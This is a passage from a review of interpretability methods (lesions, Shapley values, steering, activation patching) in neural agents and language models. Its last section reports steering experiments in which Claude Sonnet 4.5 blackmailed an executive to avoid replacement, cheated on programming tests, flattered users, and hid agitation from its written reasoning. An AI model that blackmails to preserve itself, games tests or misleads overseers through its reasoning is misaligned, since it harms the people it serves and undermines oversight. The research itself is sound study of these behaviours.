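| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
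| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller sample scored by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of 255 model texts did.

Much of the mismatch with human aphasia may have little to do with lesions. On the prompts that asked for longer passages, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and going off topic was 33.4% in lesioned models and 32.3% in intact ones. Small models often repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely next word, as they did here. The table therefore partly compares human aphasia with the ordinary faults of small language models.

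### Studies that found a closer match

Roll and colleagues were responding to two studies, by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues (2025) and Yifan Wang and colleagues (2026), which reported that lesioned models reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblances. For example, key lesions were closest to anomic aphasia, whose main symptom is trouble finding words. But a lesion can be closer to one type of aphasia than to the others and still be far from all of them.

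In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter language model, without removing any. They then gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that stroke patients had also taken. Using data from 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentences, they had built a statistical model that predicts the location of brain damage from a person's errors. They fed it the damaged language model's errors and compared the predicted brain damage with the actual damage in the five patients who made the most similar errors.

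The prediction matched these patients better than randomly chosen ones in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions, where chance would give about 50%. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

This is weaker evidence about the language model than it may seem, because the statistical model learned from these same patients which errors go with which brain damage. Given any set of errors similar to theirs, it will tend to predict similar damage, even if the errors came from a random-number generator. A better control would be to put invented error profiles through the same procedure. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not show a shared mechanism. They also found far fewer sound-based errors in the language model than in patients, which agrees with Roll and colleagues. This makes sense because these models generate chunks of text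 and don't assemble words from sounds.

The effects of damage at different depths varied between studies. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five layers were relatively robust to damage, whereas Roll and colleagues found early damage the most harmful. Yang and colleagues (2026), who lesioned models that name pictures, reported that damage to late layers produced invented words, which Roll and colleagues saw mostly after damage to the first half of the model. The models, tasks and forms of damage all differed, so it is too soon to link particular symptoms to particular depths.

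### Searching for lesions that produce a symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reversed the usual procedure by starting from a type of aphasia and searching for a lesion that would produce it. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless loops. They then removed each attention head on its own and ranked the heads by how aphasic the model's answer became. Next, they removed heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, and restored any heads whose removal proved unnecessary.

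The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, which covered 11 models, two storytelling tasks and three targets: aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia (broken, effortful speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). In a comparison of methods on 42 cases, the 2025 method of Chengcheng Wang and colleagues reached the target in only 2. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

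A search through so many combinations of heads may find one that happens to give the intended answer to a particular prompt, so the effect needs to be tested on other prompts. It did not carry over to new prompts, where the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in 1 of 184 answers. The lesions still did general damage. Models with successful lesions typically got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before.

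The lesions also failed to separate Broca's aphasia from Wernicke's. Lesions for the two types typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times as many as expected by chance. This overlap and the failure on new prompts make it hard to accept the paper's claim that its lesions isolate circuits for distinct language functions.

Steering worked better than lesions. The researchers recorded the model's activity while it read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, then added the average difference between the two sets of recordings to an intact model's activity as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier labelled 67 of 153 steered answers as the intended type, compared with 1 of 139 answers after lesions in the same models. The models therefore have internal patterns that distinguish the two types of speech, although the search found no set of heads that reliably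 controls them.

The researchers then tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching pattern from the damaged models' activity. In 53 of 54 cases, the answer no longer counted as the target type, but 52 of those answers were scrambled rather than healthy speech. Removing a random pattern eliminated the symptom almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases, so losing a symptom did not show that the model had recovered.

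## Removing parts in combination

If an agent has two parts that can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still does it. An experimenter who lesions one part at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. Single lesions can also mislead when parts work against each other. If one part disrupts the agent's behaviour and another suppresses the disruption, removing only the suppressor does great damage, but an agent without either part would behave normally.

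Both arrangements occur in real systems. Gong, Lu and colleagues found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing a group of attention heads together with their backups from the language model GPT-2 small does 1.9 times the summed damage of their separate lesions. In the classic case of opposition, James Sprague reported in 1966 that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain partly recovered their vision after a second lesion, in the midbrain on the other side. Results like this are called *paradoxical lesion effects*.

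### The Shapley value

A hypothetical agent has three parts, A, B and C, and scores 100 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. Removing C alone lowers the score to 0, while removing A or B alone leaves it at 100. Single lesions therefore show no role for A or B, although removing both also lowers the score to 0.

The *Shapley value* is another way to divide credit among the parts. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The experimenter starts with no parts, adds them one at a time, and records how much the score rises with each addition. The experimenter then repeats this for every possible order, and each part's Shapley value is the average rise it produces.

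| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

For a system of $n$ parts, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are intact, the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in order $R$.

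Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four axioms, which no other way of dividing the score satisfies together:

- *Efficiency:* the values add up to the score of the intact system (strictly, to the difference between that score and the score with every part removed).
- *Symmetry:* two parts that add the same amount to every combination, such as A and B, have the same value.
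- *Dummy player:* a part that never adds anything has a value of zero.
- *Additivity:* if the score is the sum of two other scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

The axioms make the division fair, but the Shapley value doesn't measure the same thing as a single lesion. A single lesion tests whether the intact agent needs part $i$, while the Shapley value is the average amount that $i$ adds, mostly to damaged versions of the agent. Removing $i$ from the intact agent corresponds to the orders in which $i$ comes last, which are only $1/n$ of the total. In a network with 51 connections, the single lesion therefore gets about 2% of the weight in a connection's Shapley value, and much of the rest goes to networks that are missing many other connections.

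### From game theory to lesions

Ruppin, whose evolved forager had a command neuron, helped bring the Shapley value into lesion studies. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues had questioned whether single lesions were adequate even for simple neuronal systems in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003). Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis* in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004). They demonstrated it on a model of a nervous system and on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presented a version for larger networks.

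A system of $n$ parts has $2^n$ combinations of intact and missing parts, and researchers who work with animals or patients rarely have data on all of them. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, studied 148 stroke patients and divided each side of the brain into eight regions. Each side had 256 possible combinations, but they had only 77 patients for the left and 72 for the right, so they trained a program to predict scores for the combinations without data.

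The results depended heavily on how the program was trained. The training data could include the exact percentage of each region that the stroke had destroyed, or only a label of "intact" or "damaged". With one type of predictor, the two methods ranked the regions in unrelated orders (rank correlations of −0.21 for the left side and −0.05 for the right, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Another type gave more consistent rankings, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.46. Researchers cannot resolve the disagreement by creating the missing lesions in patients, but they can create such lesions in an artificial network.

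### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compressed each frame into six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. It had 51 connections and 19 neurons, including 12 inputs and one output for each of the six possible actions.

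An evolutionary program designed both the network's wiring and its weights. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran it 32 times and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. That score was presumably lucky, because the network averaged only 337 in later tests. It had clearly learned something, since it scored only 175 when the researchers fed it noise and 129 when they shuffled its weights, and random play scores 148. But it was a weak player compared with people, who average 1,652.

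The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection on its own, running 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. They removed a neuron by cutting all its connections. The most damaging neurons to remove were two inputs, −1 and −9 (inputs have negative numbers). Removing neuron 0 cut 11 connections and did little harm. Yet cutting just one of those 11, the neuron's connection to itself, ruined the agent's play and did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

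They then estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its connection to itself ranked first among the connections. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 was the only one with a large negative value, which means the agent did better on average without it. Cutting this connection alone had made no particular difference, but cutting it together with neuron 0's connection to itself restored the agent's play.

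Recordings would not have exposed the problem. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured the correlations between the neurons' activities and how much each single lesion changed them. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The changes in correlation and the drops in score agreed because both described the effects of removing one part at a time, so neither could serve as a check on the other.

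### Why the agent froze

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 strongly excites it, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself, which keeps its activity low enough for the intact network to choose other actions. Without this self-inhibition, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent does nothing too often. Output 4, one of the actions the intact network chose most, is especially vulnerable because it is driven by input −1, which tends to be inactive when input −4 is active.

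If the input from −4 is missing as well, neuron 0 never becomes active enough to win, and it no longer needs the inhibition. Removing the whole neuron cuts both connections at once, which is why it did so little harm. A simplified version, with invented scores, shows the same pattern:

| Input from −4 | Self-inhibition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
| Cut | Intact | 100 |
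| Cut | Cut | 100 |

Adding the self-inhibition first leaves the score at 100, and adding it after the input raises the score from 0 to 100. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 50. Adding the input first lowers the score by 100, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −50.

This explains the ranking of the connections, but not why neuron 0 came first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's high value to its self-inhibition. But removing the neuron also removes the input that makes the inhibition necessary, so if this explanation is right, the agent should play about as well without the neuron. Since removing neuron 0 alone did little harm, its high value must come from networks that were also missing other neurons, which the explanation does not cover.

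The researchers note that the arrangement is wasteful, because evolution could have removed the disruptive input instead of adding a brake. The result is also relevant to an old explanation of the Sprague effect, in which the first lesion leaves one of two competing regions unopposed and the second removes that region's influence. The network's weights were fixed, so it could not heal or rewire itself. Inhibition between competing parts is therefore enough to produce a paradoxical lesion effect, although this does not establish that the same thing happens in cats.

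### Interaction scores

The Shapley value gives each part a single number, which doesn't reveal which other parts it depends on. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, therefore define an interaction score for each pair:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i\,|\,j\ \text{removed}} - \phi_{j\,|\,i\ \text{removed}}$$

The first term is the Shapley value of $i$ and $j$ treated as one part. The second and third terms are the value of each part when the other part is missing. A negative score indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates synergy.

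In the three-part example, A and B treated as one part have a value of 50. Each also has a value of 50 when the other is missing, so their interaction is 50 − 50 − 50 = −50. A and C together have a value of 100. A has a value of 0 without C, and C has a value of 50 without A, so their interaction is 100 − 0 − 50 = +50.

The word "synergy" can be misleading, however. In the simplified Space Invaders mechanism, the input from −4 contributes −100 alone, the self-inhibition contributes 0 alone, and the two together contribute 0. Their interaction is therefore 0 − (−100) − 0 = +100, although the agent does just as well with both removed. In the real network, this pair had the strongest synergy of all because the self-inhibition prevented the input from doing harm.

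Fakhar and Hilgetag counted a pair of connections as paradoxical if one had a negative value when the other was missing and a positive value when the other was intact. They found several such pairs, but the number depends on their arbitrary choice to ignore all scores within two standard deviations of the mean.

### Sampling and cost

The 51 connections have $2^{51}$ combinations, or about two million billion. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their lesions as exhaustive, but only the single lesions were. For the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 random orders. Each order of 51 connections requires about 51 lesioned networks and each order of 19 neurons about 19, which gives the total of 70,000. The networks played 16 games each, or more than a million in all.

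Averaging over random orders gives an unbiased estimate. If a part's contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the experimenter samples $m$ orders, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The error is about 3% of $\sigma$ with 1,000 orders. The interaction scores need several Shapley values per pair, so the researchers used only 100 orders for them, which raises the error to 10% of $\sigma$.

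Shapley values can be calculated exactly only for models with few parts. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of evaluations for a model with 32 layers as $32 \times 2^{32}$. Testing each combination once and reusing the result reduces this to $2^{32}$, which is still 4.3 billion. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) proposed an adaptive method that directs further samples during the experiment to where they are most useful.

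### Uses on large models

Dixit and colleagues analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight alternative sub-networks called *experts*. For each token, a router selects two experts per layer. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts and measured the model's performance in arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. This took nearly nine days on one graphics processor.

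One expert in the first layer mattered for all the tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for every task, but in later layers the important experts differed between arithmetic, languages and capitals.

The researchers then tested the arithmetic ranking on word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert, while removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking evidently carries over to a related task. But this test compares only the two ends of the ranking, so it doesn't show whether single lesions would have produced an equally good ranking with far less work.

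Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, provide a more direct comparison. They looked for the five attention heads, out of 1,024, that contribute most to an ability of Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest method was to remove each head alone and pick the five whose removal harmed the ability most. A slower method removed the single most important head, tested all the others again in the damaged model, and repeated this until it had five.

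The paper's own method removes random sets of heads and fits a regression, assuming that each head has a fixed effect regardless of which others are missing and that most heads have no effect. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after the five heads selected by each method were removed.

| Ability | Single lesions (1,024 evaluations) | One after another (5,120) | Random sets and regression (100 or 200) |
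|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Choosing the heads one after another did more damage than choosing them by single lesions in all four cases, as expected if the effect of removing a head depends on which others are missing. The regression treats such interactions as noise, but it usually did nearly as much damage as the single-lesion method, or more, with at most a fifth of the evaluations. It did worse on rhyming.

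Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimated the interactions between heads. They removed random combinations of heads from the same model, three layers at a time, and tested it on history questions. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. When the researchers removed many heads, taking interactions into account in choosing them preserved more accuracy than considering only each head's separate effect.

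Bair and colleagues found that removing the heads chosen by their regression with 300 evaluations damaged mathematical ability about as much as removing those chosen by *ProxySPEX* with 500, although Butler and colleagues had used 5,000. The two findings are compatible because breaking an ability only requires finding a few important heads. Interactions matter most when removing many heads without breaking the ability, since that requires knowing which heads can be removed together.

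Some researchers apply the Shapley value to an agent's larger components. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided language-model agents into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Four modules give only 16 combinations, so they tested them all. They replaced modules with versions run by a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, rather than deleting them. A planning module with a value of zero may therefore still be essential to the agent, but no better than Llama's version. *SkillShapley* (2026) calculates Shapley values for the individual steps of an agent's written instructions.

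A method described as "Shapley" may not involve removing any parts. *SHAPE* (2026), for example, ranks experts with a "Shapley-style" formula based on recordings of which experts the router activates together. *SHAPE* acknowledges that this does not recover the exact Shapley value.

### What the number leaves out

A Shapley value does not show what a part computes. In the Space Invaders analysis, one connection had a large positive value and another had a large negative value. To explain these values, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look up what neuron 0 does and record the activity of the inputs. They describe the ranking as a first step that shows which parts to examine.

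The value also depends on the chosen score. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed some of the sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Their score was how reliably the worm reached an attractive chemical. A pair of neurons called ASH had a negative value, although other experiments showed that it helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals, so this score alone could make ASH look like a defect. Rankings can also differ between tasks of the same kind. *TACTICL* (2026) calculated exact values for the layers of TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and found no order of importance that held across 47 datasets.

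Finally, the value depends on how the experimenter divides the system. If the experimenter treats A and B in the three-part example as a single part, that part and C are each useless without the other, so each gets 50. C's value falls from 66.7 to 50, although C and the agent haven't changed. Likewise, a neuron's value is not the sum of the values of its connections, and experimenters can't convert a ranking of layers into a ranking of the heads inside them.

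## Adding and swapping internal activity

Damaging part of an agent can show that the agent needs that part, but seldom reveals what the part represents. Inserting activity allows a more specific prediction. If a pattern of activity represents food on the left, adding it should send the agent to the left, whereas general damage would only make the agent forage badly. Researchers can add a pattern to the existing activity (*steering*), hold units at a chosen value (*clamping*), or copy activity from another run (*activation patching*).

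### How steering works

The experimenter first needs a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each unit. A common method is to record the average activity in two sets of situations that differ in one respect and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Another is to use the weights of a linear decoder, because moving the activity in their direction raises the decoder's reading fastest. The experimenter then adds the vector to the network's activity $h$ while the agent is running:

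$$h' = h + s\,R\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $R$ is the typical length of the activity at that layer and $s$ is the strength. If $R$ is 5, a strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 1, and a strength of −0.2 subtracts it. In a transformer, experimenters usually add the vector to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

Adding any large enough vector to an agent's internal activity can change its behaviour, so the most important control is to add random vectors of the same length. In a layer with $d$ units, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the one for the concept being tested is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 units. A random vector therefore disturbs the network while adding almost none of the concept. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers language models with a vector derived from positive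 and negative passages. Its controls are random vectors at right angles to one another, with the same length as the real vector at each steering strength.

The experimenter should also add the vector at several strengths. A real effect should normally grow with strength and reverse when the sign changes, at least until the vector is so strong that behaviour breaks down. Adding the vector at an unrelated layer or moment tests whether the layer or timing matters.

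### How activation patching works

Suppose an agent turns left when food is on the left of a maze and right when it is on the right. To find out which part of the network carries this information, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the agent with the food on the left and store its activations.
2. Run it in the same maze with the food on the right.
3. Repeat the run with the food on the right, but replace one part's activity with the stored activity from the other run.

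Let $m$ be the network's output for "left" minus its output for "right". The normalised effect of the patch is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{right}}}{m_{\text{left}} - m_{\text{right}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change $m$, and an effect of 1 means the outputs favour left as strongly as they do with the food on the left. If $m$ is 4 with the food on the left, −2 with the food on the right and 1 after the patch, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unreliable when $m$ is nearly the same in the two original runs.

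If the patch had raised $m$ only from −2 to −0.5, the effect would be 0.25, but the agent would still turn right. Counting changed moves misses such partial effects. When Arghal and colleagues copied single layers between runs of a language model in a grid world, the chosen move never changed, but some layers may still have shifted the model's preference between moves.

As controls, the experimenter can patch unrelated parts, or patch the same part from a run that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls. Neither should have much effect. To check that the procedure works, the experimenter can copy the entire internal state, which should give an effect close to 1. Mixing activity from the two runs in different proportions varies the strength of the patch. Patching in the opposite direction may give a different result, because a part that is enough to produce a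 behaviour may not be necessary for it.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Two groups have tested whether altering an agent's decoded plans changes what it does. Their agents play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Both groups studied a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. The network has no built-in model of the game, but it has a separate set of units for each square of the grid, so researchers can edit what it represents about a single square.

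Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained decoders to read several kinds of information about the future. One predicted the direction in which the agent would next leave each square, if it was going to visit that square at all. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next move off each square. The researchers then edited the activity to change the decoder's reading and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. For a decoder with weights $p$, the edit was

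$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the reading $h \cdot p$ to at least $\alpha$. If the reading is already that high, the formula leaves the activity unchanged. The researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ for each decoder and reported the best, because low values had little effect and high values could make the agent act at random.

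| What the decoder predicts | Accuracy (F1 score) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended | At least one success in three alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and 100 is perfect. The decoder for the agent's direction was fairly accurate, but editing that information rarely changed the agent's move. With the decoders alone, researchers would have greatly overestimated how much the direction information influences the agent's moves. The network may work out the agent's steps mainly from where the boxes need to go.

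For the last column, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, because they had noticed that the agent tended to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end. But three attempts would succeed more often than one anyway. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance, at least one would work 87% of the time, and for the agent's direction the figure would be 20%. The observed rates are close to these, so the increase is not evidence for the dead-end explanation.

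Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they could make an agent follow a different plan through a whole level. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for one of the boxes. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the decoder's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

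Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, the researchers repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, decoder vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
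| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, used as a control, diverted the agent to the long route in roughly 30% of cases, so disturbing the squares on the short route is evidently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The results with random vectors also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route, and five sets is a small sample. The evidence is strongest for the box's route in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

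Bush and colleagues could control the agent's route almost perfectly, far above the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues found, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues gave the agent two workable routes and edited several squares at once, repeating most of the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels, where many alternative moves are presumably bad, and edited only the current square. They suspect that some edits failed because the network's information about other squares still contradicted them. The 7.1% therefore measures how well one local edit controls the agent, and doesn't show that the agent ignores information about its own direction.

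### What the edits add to the case for planning

These experiments provide the evidence missing for ForageWorld. The agent represents a route it has not yet taken, and changing that representation changes the route. Bush and colleagues specified only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan switched to the long route within four steps, which suggests that the edit changed the plan as well as the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues' box decoder predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

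The evidence that the agent compares possible plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases where the decoded plan starts with an obvious but unworkable route and then changes to a longer one. They also found that the decoded plans became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before moving. They interpret this as a search that extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions, but could not find any estimate in the network of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. It might instead keep improving a single plan by rules of thumb, which would also explain why extra time helps.

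### Making foragers act as if they were hungry

An edit can also target an internal condition, such as hunger. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, evolved simulated foragers that eat from scattered patches of food in a flat world and lose energy as they move. Each forager has a network with 40 recurrent units and senses its own energy and whatever lies in front of it, including other foragers.

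When the researchers removed all the food, groups of ten foragers gathered. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell to about 17 units, compared with 36 when the foragers could not sense one another. Holding their energy at a lower level made them gather faster and more closely. This makes sense if another forager is a sign of nearby food, since a hungry forager has more to gain from approaching others.

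Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the activity of two of the 40 units in the network they analysed changed steadily with energy. To test whether these units influenced behaviour, they fixed one forager in place, 50 distance units in front of another that was free to move. They then clamped the two units in the free forager to the values they normally had at an energy of 10, while its actual energy stayed between 20 and 35.

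| Actual energy | Steps to reach the other forager, units free | Steps to reach it, units clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,411 | 86 |
| 25 | 3,192 | 507 |
| 30 | 8,476 | 627 |
| 35 | Not reached in 10,000 | 709 |

The effect is large and in the predicted direction. The clamp changed only two of the units that respond to the energy sensor, and the sensor itself still gave the correct reading. Chaturvedi's statement in the Donders Institute's *Linking neuroscience to social-science using AI-agents* that the agents were "tricked into sensing that they were hungry" is therefore not strictly accurate. The table also shows that other units must matter, because the clamped foragers' time rose from 86 to 709 steps across energy levels. If energy affected the approach only through the two clamped units, they would have taken equally long at every level.

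The paper reports no runs in which the researchers clamped two unrelated units, so it is unclear how much clamping any two units would speed up the approach. Another good test would be to clamp the same units to their high-energy value in a hungry forager, which should delay the approach. The five repeats at each energy level used the same trained network, and Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the size of the effect varies between networks.

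### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can steer a language model with concepts that would be hard to locate in a forager. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that represent emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Researchers can study what these patterns do without deciding whether "emotion" is the right word for them.

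The researchers began with 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers then recorded the model's activity as it read the stories, starting at the 50th token, and averaged it. The vector for emotion $e$ was

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

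which is the average for that emotion minus the average for all of them. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, so that the vectors would contain less unrelated information.

Activity along the vectors depended on meaning as well as on emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000 milligrams in otherwise identical messages.

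#### Preferences

The first steering experiment used 64 activities, from helping with creative writing to defrauding elderly people. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered as controls. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against another would be chosen 77% of the time after the increase and 15% of the time after the decrease.

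Across 35 vectors, the more active a vector was for preferred activities, the more it tended to raise ratings when added, with a correlation of 0.85. The vectors were added at a strength of 0.5, meaning that each was half as long as the model's typical internal activity. In a separate test at this strength, the model no longer described the activities properly. When asked what it is like to defraud elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preferences may have come from misreading the options. At a strength of 0.3, the model still mentioned the fraud but called it delightful, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

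#### Blackmail and cheating

The other experiments used much weaker steering, with strengths of at most 0.1. In one, the model played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another, the model had to write programs but could not pass all the tests without cheating.

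| Test | Strength | Unsteered | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, one programming task | 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven programming tasks | 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the 22% as an average across a set of scenarios, but the paper gives it for a single scenario.

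Adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail and subtracting it prevented blackmail, which is good evidence that the direction of steering matters, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to do both. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither steering in itself nor negative emotion in general explains the increase with "desperate". These reductions also make the falls to zero less informative than the rises. Blackmail requires the model to notice an opportunity and carry out a plan, and many kinds of interference might prevent that. Testing random vectors of equal length would show how many do. Steering might also change the blackmail rate by changing how often the model recognises the test.

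Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At high strengths, the model told the whole company about the affair, which the researchers did not count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Someone who measured only the blackmail rate would have mistaken this behaviour for an improvement.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but the model called the paintings a gift when "loving" was added at a strength of 0.1.

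Steering did not always leave visible signs in the text. The model's reasoning on a programming task included outbursts in capital letters when "calm" was subtracted. The model cheated just as often when "desperate" was added, but its reasoning looked composed. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning for agitation would have missed the second case.

### A replication attempt in Llama 3.1 8B

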